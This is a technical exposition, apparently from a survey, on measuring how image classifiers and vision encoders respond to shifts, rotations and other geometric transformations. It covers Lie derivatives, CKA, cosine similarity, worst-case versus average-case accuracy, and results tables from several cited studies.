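A fitted map describes one transformation of a fixed size. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measured how fast a network's output starts to change as the transformation grows from zero. If $T_t$ is a shift by $t$ pixels or a rotation by angle $t$, the Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} T_t^{-1} f(T_t(x)).$$

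The inverse $T_t^{-1}$ moves a feature map back into place, so a perfectly equivariant layer has a derivative of zero. Label scores have no position to restore, so the formula gives their rate of change. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative divided by the number of outputs, averaged over pictures. Suppose a shift of 0.1 pixels raises one of a network's two outputs by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01. The rates are about 0.1 and −0.1 per pixel, so the error is about (0.1² + (−0.1)²)/2, or 0.01.

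The derivative also splits by layer. If the network first computes $h$ and then $f$,

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + J_f\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where the matrix $J_f$ contains the sensitivities of $f$ to its inputs. The first term is the error that $f$ adds, and the second is the error from $h$ after $f$ has magnified or reduced it. Errors from different layers can cancel, so the sizes of the contributions don't have to add up to the size of the total.

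On 100 ImageNet photographs, subsampling and nonlinear functions caused much of the error in convolutional networks. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which cuts the picture into patches. Each layer of ResNet-50 contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the main cause in all three cases. A test with whole-pixel shifts largely missed the error from the nonlinear functions.

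Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 trained classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance errors, and at equal accuracy they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Zhang's blur reduced ResNet-50's error, but larger models, more data and better training often reduced it as much or more. Errors were higher on test photographs than on training photographs, and higher still on medical images.

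The derivative describes only the effect of very small changes to a picture. Classifier 2 in the invented example kept its label for shifts of up to 2 pixels and changed it at 3, but its derivative at the starting point might be close to zero. Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of up to 10 pixels, so this limitation probably doesn't undermine their comparison across models, but it could mislead someone who tests a single network. They also used bilinear interpolation, which has kinks at whole-pixel positions, where they took the derivative.

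### Nearly constant features

A network that gives every picture the same features has a Lie derivative of zero, which is a perfect score even though the features don't distinguish between pictures. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found a case of this problem in networks that process sets of points. They divided the length of the derivative by the length of the features.

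| Network | Lie-derivative score | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained on rotated data | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated data | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The untrained network scored best on the Lie derivative because its features barely changed with the input. Dividing by the features' length didn't correct this, since nearly constant features can still be large. The equivariant network came last because the score assumes a particular rule for how features should rotate, and this network follows a different one.

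Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure in the last column, doesn't require such a rule. It takes a set of pictures and computes a table $K$ of similarities between the features of every pair, then a second table $K'$ for the transformed copies. After centring both tables, it compares them:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{j,k} K_{jk}K'_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k} K_{jk}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j,k} K_{jk}'^2}}.$$

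If a transformation rotates all the feature vectors together, their pairwise similarities stay the same and centred kernel alignment (CKA) is 1. If all pictures have identical features, the centred similarity tables contain only zeros and CKA is undefined. Across image and physics tasks, training on rotated data usually raised CKA in the last layer, but not in the task of colouring black-and-white pictures.

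CKA is a poor choice for small shifts because it doesn't detect aliasing. In one experiment, subsampling raised the direct equivariance error by 62%, and filtering before subsampling removed most of that increase. Schlesinger and colleagues report that CKA misses this kind of damage. A CKA of 1 also doesn't prove that the features follow a consistent transformation rule.

*SEIS* gives each layer two scores. The equivariance score is high if a linear map can recover the spatial information after a transformation, and the invariance score is high if that information also stays in the same arrangement. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, equivariance started at about 0.95 and fell with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Training on transformed pictures raised both scores in the deepest layer. However, Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score incorrectly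 drops when a rotation also mixes channels.

### What a cosine of 0.95 means

The simplest comparison uses the angle between two feature vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. No particular cosine value separates invariant features from the rest. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a classifier that uses only the sign of the second number gives them different labels.

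Lee and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks when they moved objects across a white background. For large objects, ResNet-50's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.945 with the features for the top-left position. Yet a linear classifier trained on those features predicted with 99.2% accuracy whether the object was in the left or right half, while fully invariant features would have allowed only chance accuracy.

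A cosine similarity is easier to interpret when compared with the values for unrelated pictures. If pictures of different objects typically have a cosine of 0.93, then 0.945 is low for two copies of the same object. Nearest-neighbour retrieval includes this comparison automatically.

Symmetry in the test images can also distort the result. A rotated "0" can look much like the original, so even features that depend strongly on orientation may barely change. For this reason, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) used a handwritten Japanese character with few symmetries for its test of 360 rotated copies.

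### Recognising an object and noticing its rotation

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, measured cosine similarity for four vision encoders, which turn pictures into features. These were CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The pictures were printed and handwritten characters, including some from Omniglot, a collection of 50 scripts. Similarity was high up to about 30 degrees of rotation and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2.

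The researchers then gave six full models pairs of pictures with the question "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" They rotated Omniglot characters by 10 to 90 degrees and photographs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The table shows how often the models correctly answered yes. The last column shows how often they correctly named the object in the photographs.

| Model | Rotation recognised, Omniglot | Rotation recognised, photographs | Object named |
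|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.0% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6% | 55.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 13.5% | 29.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 85.3% | 100% |

Naming a rotated object requires invariance, but noticing the rotation requires features that change with it. The low scores in the middle columns therefore aren't evidence that the models misclassify rotated pictures. The perfect scores in the last column are only weak evidence of invariance, because the models also received the upright photograph and could have named the object from that alone.

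The encoders retain information about rotation. A linear classifier given the features of a character and its rotated copy picked the right angle out of nine in 78% to 93% of cases, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy was highest for DINOv2, whose cosine fell most steeply. The classifier may have relied partly on traces of interpolation, since its accuracy was at least 99% for quarter turns, which leave no such traces.

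Much of the failure therefore seems to arise when the language model uses the features. Idefics2, which uses an unmodified SigLIP encoder, answered yes to almost every pair in several scripts, while the Qwen models mostly answered no. Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's recognition of rotated Malayalam characters from 34% to 85%, with only slightly more false matches. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also rejected 37% of identical Omniglot pairs, so some failures had nothing to do with rotation. Newer models have replaced several of these six, so the distinction between the two abilities is a better guide to current systems than the percentages.

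### Which changes reach the output

How much a feature change matters depends on how later steps use the features. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's features to label each region of a photograph. It then transformed the photograph, moved the resulting features back into place and passed them to the classifier. The classifier's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, barely changed after a cyclic shift (0.762 to 0.760) but fell to 0.456 after a quarter turn. DINOv2's features encode position, but the paper concludes that the classifier had learned largely to ignore this information. A classifier trained on little data might not learn to do so.

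Results also depend on which layer is measured. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) trained classifiers on successive layers of vision transformers to solve rotation puzzles. For realistic scenes and some block figures, the early and middle layers contained the necessary information, but most models, with the exception of DINOv3, lost it towards the final layers. A tester who measures only the last layer could conclude that a network never encoded the rotation, even though a system that uses its middle layers would still have that information.

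## The worst result over a fixed range of transformations

A worst-case test fixes a transformation range, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees, and asks whether anything in it makes the classifier fail. A single failure is enough for the picture to count as lost. For a range $S$ that includes the untransformed picture, the two scores are

$$\text{worst-case consistency} = P\big(f(T(x)) = f(x)\ \text{for every } T \in S\big),$$

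$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = P\big(f(T(x)) = y\ \text{for every } T \in S\big).$$

Researchers usually publish worst-case accuracy, which also limits worst-case consistency. If a picture keeps the same predicted label over the whole range, that label is either right or wrong throughout. The share of consistently mislabeled pictures can't exceed the classifier's ordinary error rate, so worst-case consistency lies between worst-case accuracy and worst-case accuracy plus the error rate.

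Manitest and ManiFool don't fix a range but search for the smallest transformation that changes the label. If a fixed range consists of every transformation up to some distance $r$, worst-case consistency is the share of pictures for which this smallest transformation is farther away than $r$. In practice, most testers set separate limits in pixels and degrees, which makes the result easy to read, but they have to choose the limits themselves.

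### Rotations and shifts on three image collections

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet), and filled the empty areas with black. Their grid has 31 angles, spaced 2 degrees apart, and five horizontal and five vertical positions, spaced 1.5 pixels apart (12 on ImageNet), which gives 775 versions of every picture. Testing every combination is feasible because a rotation with a shift has only three parameters.

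The table compares the grid with three tests that need less computation. One applies a single random transformation, another keeps the worst of ten random transformations, and the third follows the network's gradients for 200 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for networks with standard training and then for networks trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures.

| | Untouched | One random | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Whole grid |
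|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| MNIST, random training | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random training | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, random training | 66.0 | 68.6 | 50.6 | 66.1 | 32.9 |

A program that labels every CIFAR-10 picture a ship has a worst-case accuracy of 10%, because a tenth of the pictures are ships. The standard ResNet's worst-case accuracy is 2.8%. Its worst-case consistency is at most 10.2%, which it would reach only if every picture it gets wrong before transformation kept the same wrong label under every transformation.

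Combining shifts and rotations lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On MNIST, worst-case accuracy is 89.8% for shifts alone and 71.0% for rotations alone. Even if no digit failed both tests, 61% would pass both, yet only 26% are classified correctly across the combined grid. At least 35% of the digits are therefore classified correctly under every pure shift and every pure rotation on the grid but misclassified under some combination of the two.

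Training on randomly transformed pictures largely solves the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet it raises accuracy under a random transformation by five points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowers accuracy on untouched photographs by ten points. Engstrom and colleagues got better results by drawing ten transformations of each training picture and training on the one with the highest loss. Worst-case accuracy rose to 97.3% on MNIST, 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, where accuracy on untouched photographs stayed at 76.1%. Training took about six times as long. Taking a vote among the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each picture raised the best worst-case results further, to 98%, 82% and 56%.

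Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not give this protection. It lowered worst-case accuracy on MNIST from 26.0% to 1.2% and raised it on CIFAR-10 only from 2.8% to 6.0%. The same kind of training made ResNet-50 much steadier on ImageNet-P, so a good flip rate does not guarantee a good worst-case score.

### How search effort enters the score

If a random transformation changes the label of picture $x$ with probability $s(x)$, its change share, then $k$ independent draws find at least one change with probability

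$$1 - \big(1 - s(x)\big)^k.$$

If 5% of the transformations change the classifier's prediction, ten random draws have a 40% chance of including at least one such failure, and ninety draws have a 99% chance. If only one of 775 grid points causes a failure, the chances fall to 1.3% and 11%.

The expected worst-of-$k$ consistency is the average of $(1-s(x))^k$ over all pictures. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary consistency between a picture and one transformed copy, and as $k$ grows it falls towards worst-case consistency. A worst-of-10 score therefore can't be compared with a worst-of-100 score. On ImageNet, the standard network's accuracy over the same range of transformations falls from 63.4% with one draw to 47.8% with the worst of ten and 31.4% with the worst of the whole grid.

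A gradient search can take more computation than random sampling and still find a less harmful transformation. On CIFAR-10, a 200-step gradient search lowered accuracy to 62.7%, while trying one random transformation lowered it to 60.9%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss against shift and rotation for a few pictures and found many small peaks, where gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, which give the search no direction. Engstrom and colleagues raise the same doubt about ManiFool, which also follows gradients, although its MNIST scores were within 9% of Manitest's. A worst case found by gradients alone is worth checking against a few random draws.

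Adding points to a grid can reveal new failures but can't undo those already found, so a worst-case score from any finite sample is an upper bound on the true one. The ImageNet grid, with its 12-pixel spacing, can't detect a label change that occurs only after a one-pixel shift, like those that Azulay and Weiss found. The bound may still be fairly close to the true score, since the earlier finer-grid check lowered accuracy only slightly. Mathematical certificates provide a lower bound. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) proved that a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy on 100 unaltered test pictures classifies at least 65% of them correctly at every angle from −10 to 10 degrees, including the angles between grid points.

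### Recent tests with shifts and quarter turns

A "finer" grid must contain all the points of the old one. Michaeli and Soudry tested their XCiT networks on ImageNet with two grids of cyclic shifts, each with 169 points. One uses whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels in each direction, and the other uses half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| | Untouched | Whole pixels, up to 6 | Half pixels, up to 3 |
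|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (Nano), ordinary | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Small model, with APS | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Small model, alias-free | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Larger model (Small), ordinary | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Larger model, with APS | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Larger model, alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The ordinary networks do slightly better on the half-pixel grid because it reaches only half as far, even though its steps are smaller. The networks with APS do worse on it, because whole-pixel cyclic shifts of any distance can't change their labels but fractional shifts can. So the harder grid can depend on the network.

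For rotations, recent papers often give the accuracy at each angle rather than the worst-case accuracy. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trained a network called VMamba on ImageNet-100, a 100-label version of ImageNet, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees. Its accuracy at the four quarter-turn positions ranged from 85.0% to 86.5%. Its worst-case accuracy over those positions could be anywhere from about 42%, if different pictures fail at each angle, to 85%, if the same pictures fail at every angle. The rotation-equivariant version scored between 88.4% and 88.6%, and its design makes it likely that mostly the same pictures fail at each angle. Counting the pictures classified correctly at all four angles would give the exact worst-case accuracy without any new predictions.

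### Choosing the range

A failure is evidence about invariance only if a person would still give the transformed picture the same label. Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits to keep the pictures visually similar, but they report no test with human viewers.

The right limit also depends on what the pictures show. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracy on test pictures rotated in steps of one degree. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.8% on unrotated pictures to 82.5% in the worst case. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, it fell from 77.4% to 8.1%. A skin lesion has no upright position, so a full circle is a natural range for it. A person can still recognise an upside-down bird, but few photographs show one, so the 8.1% mostly reflects pictures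 that the network would rarely be given.

A fixed range also starts from each picture's existing position, so if someone wrote a digit with a slant of 20 degrees, a further 30 degrees in the same direction puts it 50 degrees from upright. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml point out that nobody knows where a given picture lies among its own natural variations. They therefore search a range around the picture that may extend beyond those variations, which can only lower the score. They also prove that invariance needn't reduce accuracy when the transformations preserve the label, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss.

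The object should also stay in view. *TASTE* (2026) enlarged MNIST pictures from 28 to 64 pixels with a black margin before training, so that shifts did not crop the digits, and found that shifts then left accuracy unchanged. Engstrom and colleagues similarly trained new networks on pictures with a black margin wide enough to prevent cropping. The table compares worst-case accuracies, in percent.

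| | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no margin | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, black margin | 83.4 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, no margin | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, black margin | 28.0 | 23.8 | 15.4 |

Cropping clearly isn't the main reason for the low combined scores. But Yang and colleagues go too far in calling the results of the two settings similar. The margin removed about two thirds of the loss from shifts on CIFAR-10 but made every score much worse on ImageNet. Because the networks with a margin were trained separately, some of these differences may come from the training rather than the test.

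Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees also turns about 15% of the frame black, and a classifier may react to the black corners rather than to the rotation. Engstrom and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. A network trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black gaps had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% when tested with black gaps but 40.6% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored gaps scored 54.0% with mirrored gaps and 41.5% with black ones. The choice of filling therefore changed a network's accuracy by up to 19 points. Training with both gave 57.0% and 52.6%. Differences of a few points in these results deserve little weight, because the standard network scored 8.1% with black gaps in this experiment and 2.8% in the main one.

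Cropping can remove the borders, but at 30 degrees the largest upright square without black corners covers only 54% of the picture. The tester also has to crop the unrotated picture in the same way, or the comparison will mix the effect of rotation with the effect of losing the edges.

Resampling is harder to avoid. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that networks trained against the worst rotations with bilinear interpolation remained highly vulnerable to rotations over the same range of angles with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel instead of averaging. A worst-case score for rotation therefore applies only to the interpolation method used to measure it.

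Gandikota and colleagues' own method suggests how large these effects can be. Before classification, it turns every picture to a standard orientation, computed from the average direction in which brightness increases along two circles. On an ideal continuous image, all rotated copies would end up identical, and worst-case accuracy would equal ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with this step classified 88.0% of untouched pictures correctly, and 68.6% in the worst case. The 19-point gap comes from the pixel grid and the picture's borders, partly because they make the computed orientation unstable. A tester can check any classifier for sensitivity to blur by rotating each picture by some angle and then back. The object ends up where it started, so any label change not caused by the borders must come from the resampling, although two rotations blur the picture more than one.

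## Why average-case and worst-case scores diverge

Engstrom and colleagues' standard MNIST network was 94.2% accurate under one random transformation but only 26.0% accurate in the worst case over the same range. The gap between the two scores depends on how the failures are spread across the images.

Consistency between a picture and a random copy, $C$, and worst-case consistency, $W$, both summarise the pictures' change shares, $s(x)$:

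$$C = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(x)], \qquad W = P\big(s(x) = 0\big).$$

Call a picture fragile if at least one allowed transformation changes its label. Let $p$ be the share of fragile pictures and $m$ their average change share. All other pictures have a change share of zero, so the average over the whole collection is $pm$, and

$$C = 1 - pm, \qquad W = 1 - p, \qquad C - W = p(1-m).$$

The gap between average-case and worst-case scores is wide when many pictures each fail under a few transformations, and narrow when a few pictures fail under nearly all of them. Suppose a tester applies eight shifts to each of 100 pictures. If 40 pictures change their label under one shift each, the label changes in 40 of 800 trials, so consistency is 95%. Worst-case consistency is 60%, because only 60 pictures keep their label under every shift. If five pictures change their label under all eight shifts, there are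 still 40 changes, but both scores are 95%.

If a paper publishes both scores, readers can calculate $m = (1-C)/(1-W)$. The same division works for error rates. In the MNIST example, 74% of the digits fail under at least one transformation, but on average those digits fail under only about 8% of the transformations. A fragile picture fails under at least one of the $n$ allowed transformations, so $m$ is at least $1/n$, and the worst-case change rate is at most $n$ times the average.

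### Crop shifts of up to 9 pixels

Shifman and Weiss measured both scores on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs whose object stays in view in every crop. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and moved a 224-pixel crop window by up to 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels. The table gives their results for the predicted label, in percent, at ranges of 1 and 9 pixels, along with $m$ calculated from those results. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures. ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-L are a small and a large version of ConvNeXt. Michaeli and colleagues built the alias-free network.

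| | Consistency, 1 pixel | Worst case, 1 pixel | $m$, 1 pixel | Consistency, up to 9 | Worst case, up to 9 | $m$, up to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 94.44 | 85.37 | 38 | 90.54 | 65.25 | 27 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.50 | 86.45 | 41 | 91.60 | 69.78 | 28 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.10 | 89.79 | 38 | 92.79 | 75.18 | 29 |
| DINOv2 | 97.60 | 93.45 | 37 | 95.87 | 84.16 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.92 | 94.35 | 37 | 96.33 | 85.65 | 26 |
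| Alias-free | 99.05 | 97.28 | 35 | 96.57 | 87.67 | 28 |

Extending the range of shifts from 1 pixel to 9 lowers ResNet-50's average consistency by 2.9 points and its worst-case consistency by 16.7. Counting diagonals, there are eight one-pixel shifts and 360 shifts of up to 9 pixels. Worst-case consistency falls more because every added shift is another chance to fail, while the average falls only because longer shifts do somewhat more harm.

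ResNet-50's fragile pictures fail under 41% of the one-pixel shifts but only 28% of the shifts of up to 9 pixels. The rate falls because the longer range raises the share of fragile pictures from 13.6% to 30.2%, and many of the newly fragile pictures fail at only a few positions.

The failures are also heavily concentrated in certain pictures. If each of the eight one-pixel shifts had an independent 5.5% chance of changing ResNet-50's label, at least one shift would change the label for about 36% of the pictures, instead of the actual 13.6%. With 360 independent shifts, practically every picture would be affected. A tester therefore can't predict the worst-case score from the average by treating the shifts as independent.

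The average-case and worst-case scores rank these six networks in the same order at all four shift ranges, although some neighbours in the table are too close to distinguish with 1,000 photographs. The order is the same because $m$ varies little from one network to another. The worst-case change rate is 2.5 to 2.9 times the average for one-pixel shifts, and 3.4 to 3.9 times the average for shifts of up to 9 pixels. The ratio may not be as stable for other transformations or other kinds of network, and in the MNIST example the corresponding ratio is almost 13.

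### Labels and nearest neighbours

Shifman and Weiss's other test counts a failure if a shift changes a picture's nearest neighbour among 1,300 others of the same class. DINOv2's rates of change on the two tests were:

| | Random shift | At least one shift |
|---|---|---|
| Label, 1 pixel | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, 1 pixel | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Label, up to 9 pixels | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, up to 9 pixels | 25.2% | 73.1% |

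The highest figure is 30 times the lowest for the same network and photographs. At a shift of one pixel, comparing neighbours instead of labels multiplies the average failure rate by 6.3, and switching from the average to the worst case multiplies it by a further 2.5, so the criterion for failure matters more here than the choice between average and worst case. The paper's headline result, that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images, uses both the stricter criterion (comparing neighbours) and the worst case.

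A change in the nearest neighbour can be a mild failure, because all the candidates belong to one class and two of them may be almost equally close to the test picture. For one photograph, of a baby with a lens cap, the nearest neighbour switched among four training pictures over 1,024 crops, and Shifman and Weiss note that the retrieved pictures resemble the original.

The label and neighbour criteria sometimes differ on which network is steadier. OpenCLIP has the lowest worst-case consistency for labels in the table, but for neighbours it beats ResNet-50 by 57.0% to 46.3% at one pixel.

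### Crop shifts and the alias-free network

The alias-free network is perfectly consistent under cyclic shifts, but under one-pixel crop shifts 2.7% of the pictures are fragile by label and 10.2% by nearest neighbour. At 9 pixels, these rise to 12.3% and 45.0%. In ConvNeXt-T, the design that the alias-free network modifies, 10.2% of the pictures are fragile by label at one pixel and 24.8% at 9 pixels. Removing aliasing seems to prevent about three quarters of the worst-case label failures at one pixel but only half at 9 pixels, where more new content enters at the edge.

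Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that selects the network's input and leaves the network unchanged. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every 140-pixel crop of a 224-pixel picture. Among the crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, it passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, that crop is usually still in the picture, one position over, and has the highest score again. The network then receives the same pixels as before.

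The score can be computed without locating the object. One version uses a filter of fixed random numbers, and another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions that stand out from their surroundings.

A counting argument gives a lower bound on worst-case consistency. A picture $n$ pixels wide has $n-k+1$ positions for a crop of width $k$ along each axis. If the picture can shift by up to $\Delta$ pixels, $n-k+1+2\Delta$ positions occur in at least one shifted version, and $n-k+1-2\Delta$ occur in all of them. Whenever the highest score lies in the shared region, every version yields the same crop. If the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere,

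$$W \ge \left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $n = 224$ and $k = 140$, the bound is $(83/87)^2$, or 91.0%, for one-pixel shifts and 42.3% for shifts of up to 9 pixels. Smaller crops raise the bound but contain less of the scene. Real scores satisfy the assumption only roughly, though every measured result was above the bound.

With the Mexican hat filter, DINOv2's worst-case consistency at one pixel rose from 62.4% to 95.1% for neighbours and from 93.5% to 98.8% for labels. At 9 pixels, it rose from 26.9% to 63.1% for neighbours and from 84.2% to 89.5% for labels. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. ConvNeXt-T lost 5.4 points of accuracy, although Shifman and Weiss call the loss negligible for any base classifier. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts. A variant with cyclic crops is 100% consistent under whole-pixel cyclic shifts and needs no retraining.

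### Random and minimal distances

A similar gap appears when the score is a distance. In addition to the minimal transformations that ManiFool finds, Kanbak and colleagues measured how far a random transformation has to go before it changes the label half the time:

$$r^* = \min\Big\{ r : P\big(f(T(x)) \neq f(x) \;\big|\; d(e,T)/\lVert x\rVert = r\big) \ge 0.5 \Big\}.$$

Random directions were picked in the space of parameters, and each step was lengthened until the transformation reached the distance $r$. This was done ten times for each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs at each distance, up to 10.

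An idealised case shows why this radius exceeds the minimal one. Suppose the label changes when one particular combination of parameters exceeds 1 in either direction, and distance counts equally in all directions. The minimal transformation then has a distance of 1. A random transformation moves only partly in the critical direction, so it has to be longer to change the label. With two parameters, half of the random transformations change the label by a distance of 1.4. With six parameters, as in affine transformations, that distance is 3.2. With 3,072 parameters, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 82.

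The gap between random and worst-case results tends to be much larger for pixel noise than for shifts and rotations, because pixel noise can alter every value separately. Much of the research on measures between the average and worst case concerns pixel noise, so its numbers don't carry over directly to geometric transformations.

On ImageNet, the random distances correlated with the minimal ones, and both rose with depth within each family of networks. The order across families differed, however, as ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks under random transformations but not consistently under minimal ones. Retraining the CIFAR-10 network on ManiFool's transformations reduced label changes by over 20% under random transformations at a distance of 2.5.

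According to the paper, thresholds other than 50% are possible. When half of all transformations at a given distance change the label, the classifier is already close to useless there. A 5% threshold would give a smaller radius and better show where failures begin.

### Sampling the failures that are likely to occur

Neither extreme has to treat all transformations in a range alike. Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, assign each transformation a probability $p(T)$ and average the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$:

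$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p}\big[f_y(T(x))\big].$$

The experiments on handwritten digits used affine transformations drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the identity. The matrix $G$ from Manitest scales this distribution so that transformations that change the pixels strongly are less likely.

The score measures something that test error does not. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, reduced a two-layer network's test error from 1.16% to 0.68%, but the network's average confidence barely changed, going from 0.94 to 0.93 under mild transformations and from 0.36 to 0.37 under severe ones. Adding a module that learns to realign the image, together with some shifted training digits, raised these scores to 0.96 and 0.53.

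A score of 0.96 leaves open which transformations cause the remaining failures. To find them, Fawzi and Frossard sample transformations with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - f_y(T(x))\big)\, p(T),$$

which is large when a transformation is both likely to occur and likely to cause an error. They use the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the parameters. At each step it proposes a nearby transformation and compares this product with its current value. The walk always accepts a higher value. It accepts a lower one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so if the product would fall from 0.02 to 0.01, the walk moves there half the time. It thus spends most of its time among probable failures but can still leave one group of them and reach another.

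For the network that scored 0.96, the walk found fairly small transformations that made the classifier label a "2" as a "7", an "8" or a "3", although a person could still read the digit easily. A search for the minimal transformation would have found only the smallest of these.

The paper also derives how many pictures a tester needs. With $M$ random pictures, the estimated score is within $t$ of the true one with probability $1-\delta$ if

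$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, that means 738 pictures. According to the theorem, the total number of transformed copies can also replace $M$ if $p(T)$ is the same for every picture. This can't be right in general. If a classifier is correct on some pictures under every transformation and wrong on others under every transformation, extra copies add no information about how common each kind of picture is.

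Fawzi and Frossard's ImageNet results come from 200 photographs with 100 transformations each. They divided each photograph into cells and distorted every cell slightly differently. Three deep networks scored 0.67 or 0.68, and a shallower one scored 0.62. For 200 photographs, the formula guarantees only that the error is below 0.10. The comparison between networks is probably more reliable than that if all four classified the same photographs. The paper gives no score for undistorted photographs, so readers can't tell how much the distortions reduced the networks' confidence.

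### A sliding scale from average to worst

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), connect the two extremes with a single formula. Let $\ell(T(x))$ be the network's loss on a transformed picture, a penalty that grows as the correct label gets a lower probability. Their score for one picture is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(T(x))^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The score is found by raising each loss to the power $q$, averaging the results and taking the $q$-th root. With $q = 1$ it is the average loss. A larger $q$ gives the largest losses more weight, and as $q$ grows without limit the score approaches the worst loss in the range. Suppose the loss is 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise, and the label changes for 5% of the transformations in the range. The score is then 0.05 for $q = 1$, 0.22 for $q = 2$, 0.74 for $q = 10$ and 0.97 for $q = 100$.

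Rice and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with combinations of mirror flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scale factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and crops of up to 4 pixels. The table shows the average scores for 1,000 pictures.

| Training | $q = 1$ | $q = 10$ | $q = 100$ | $q = 1000$ | Worst loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| With random transformations | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

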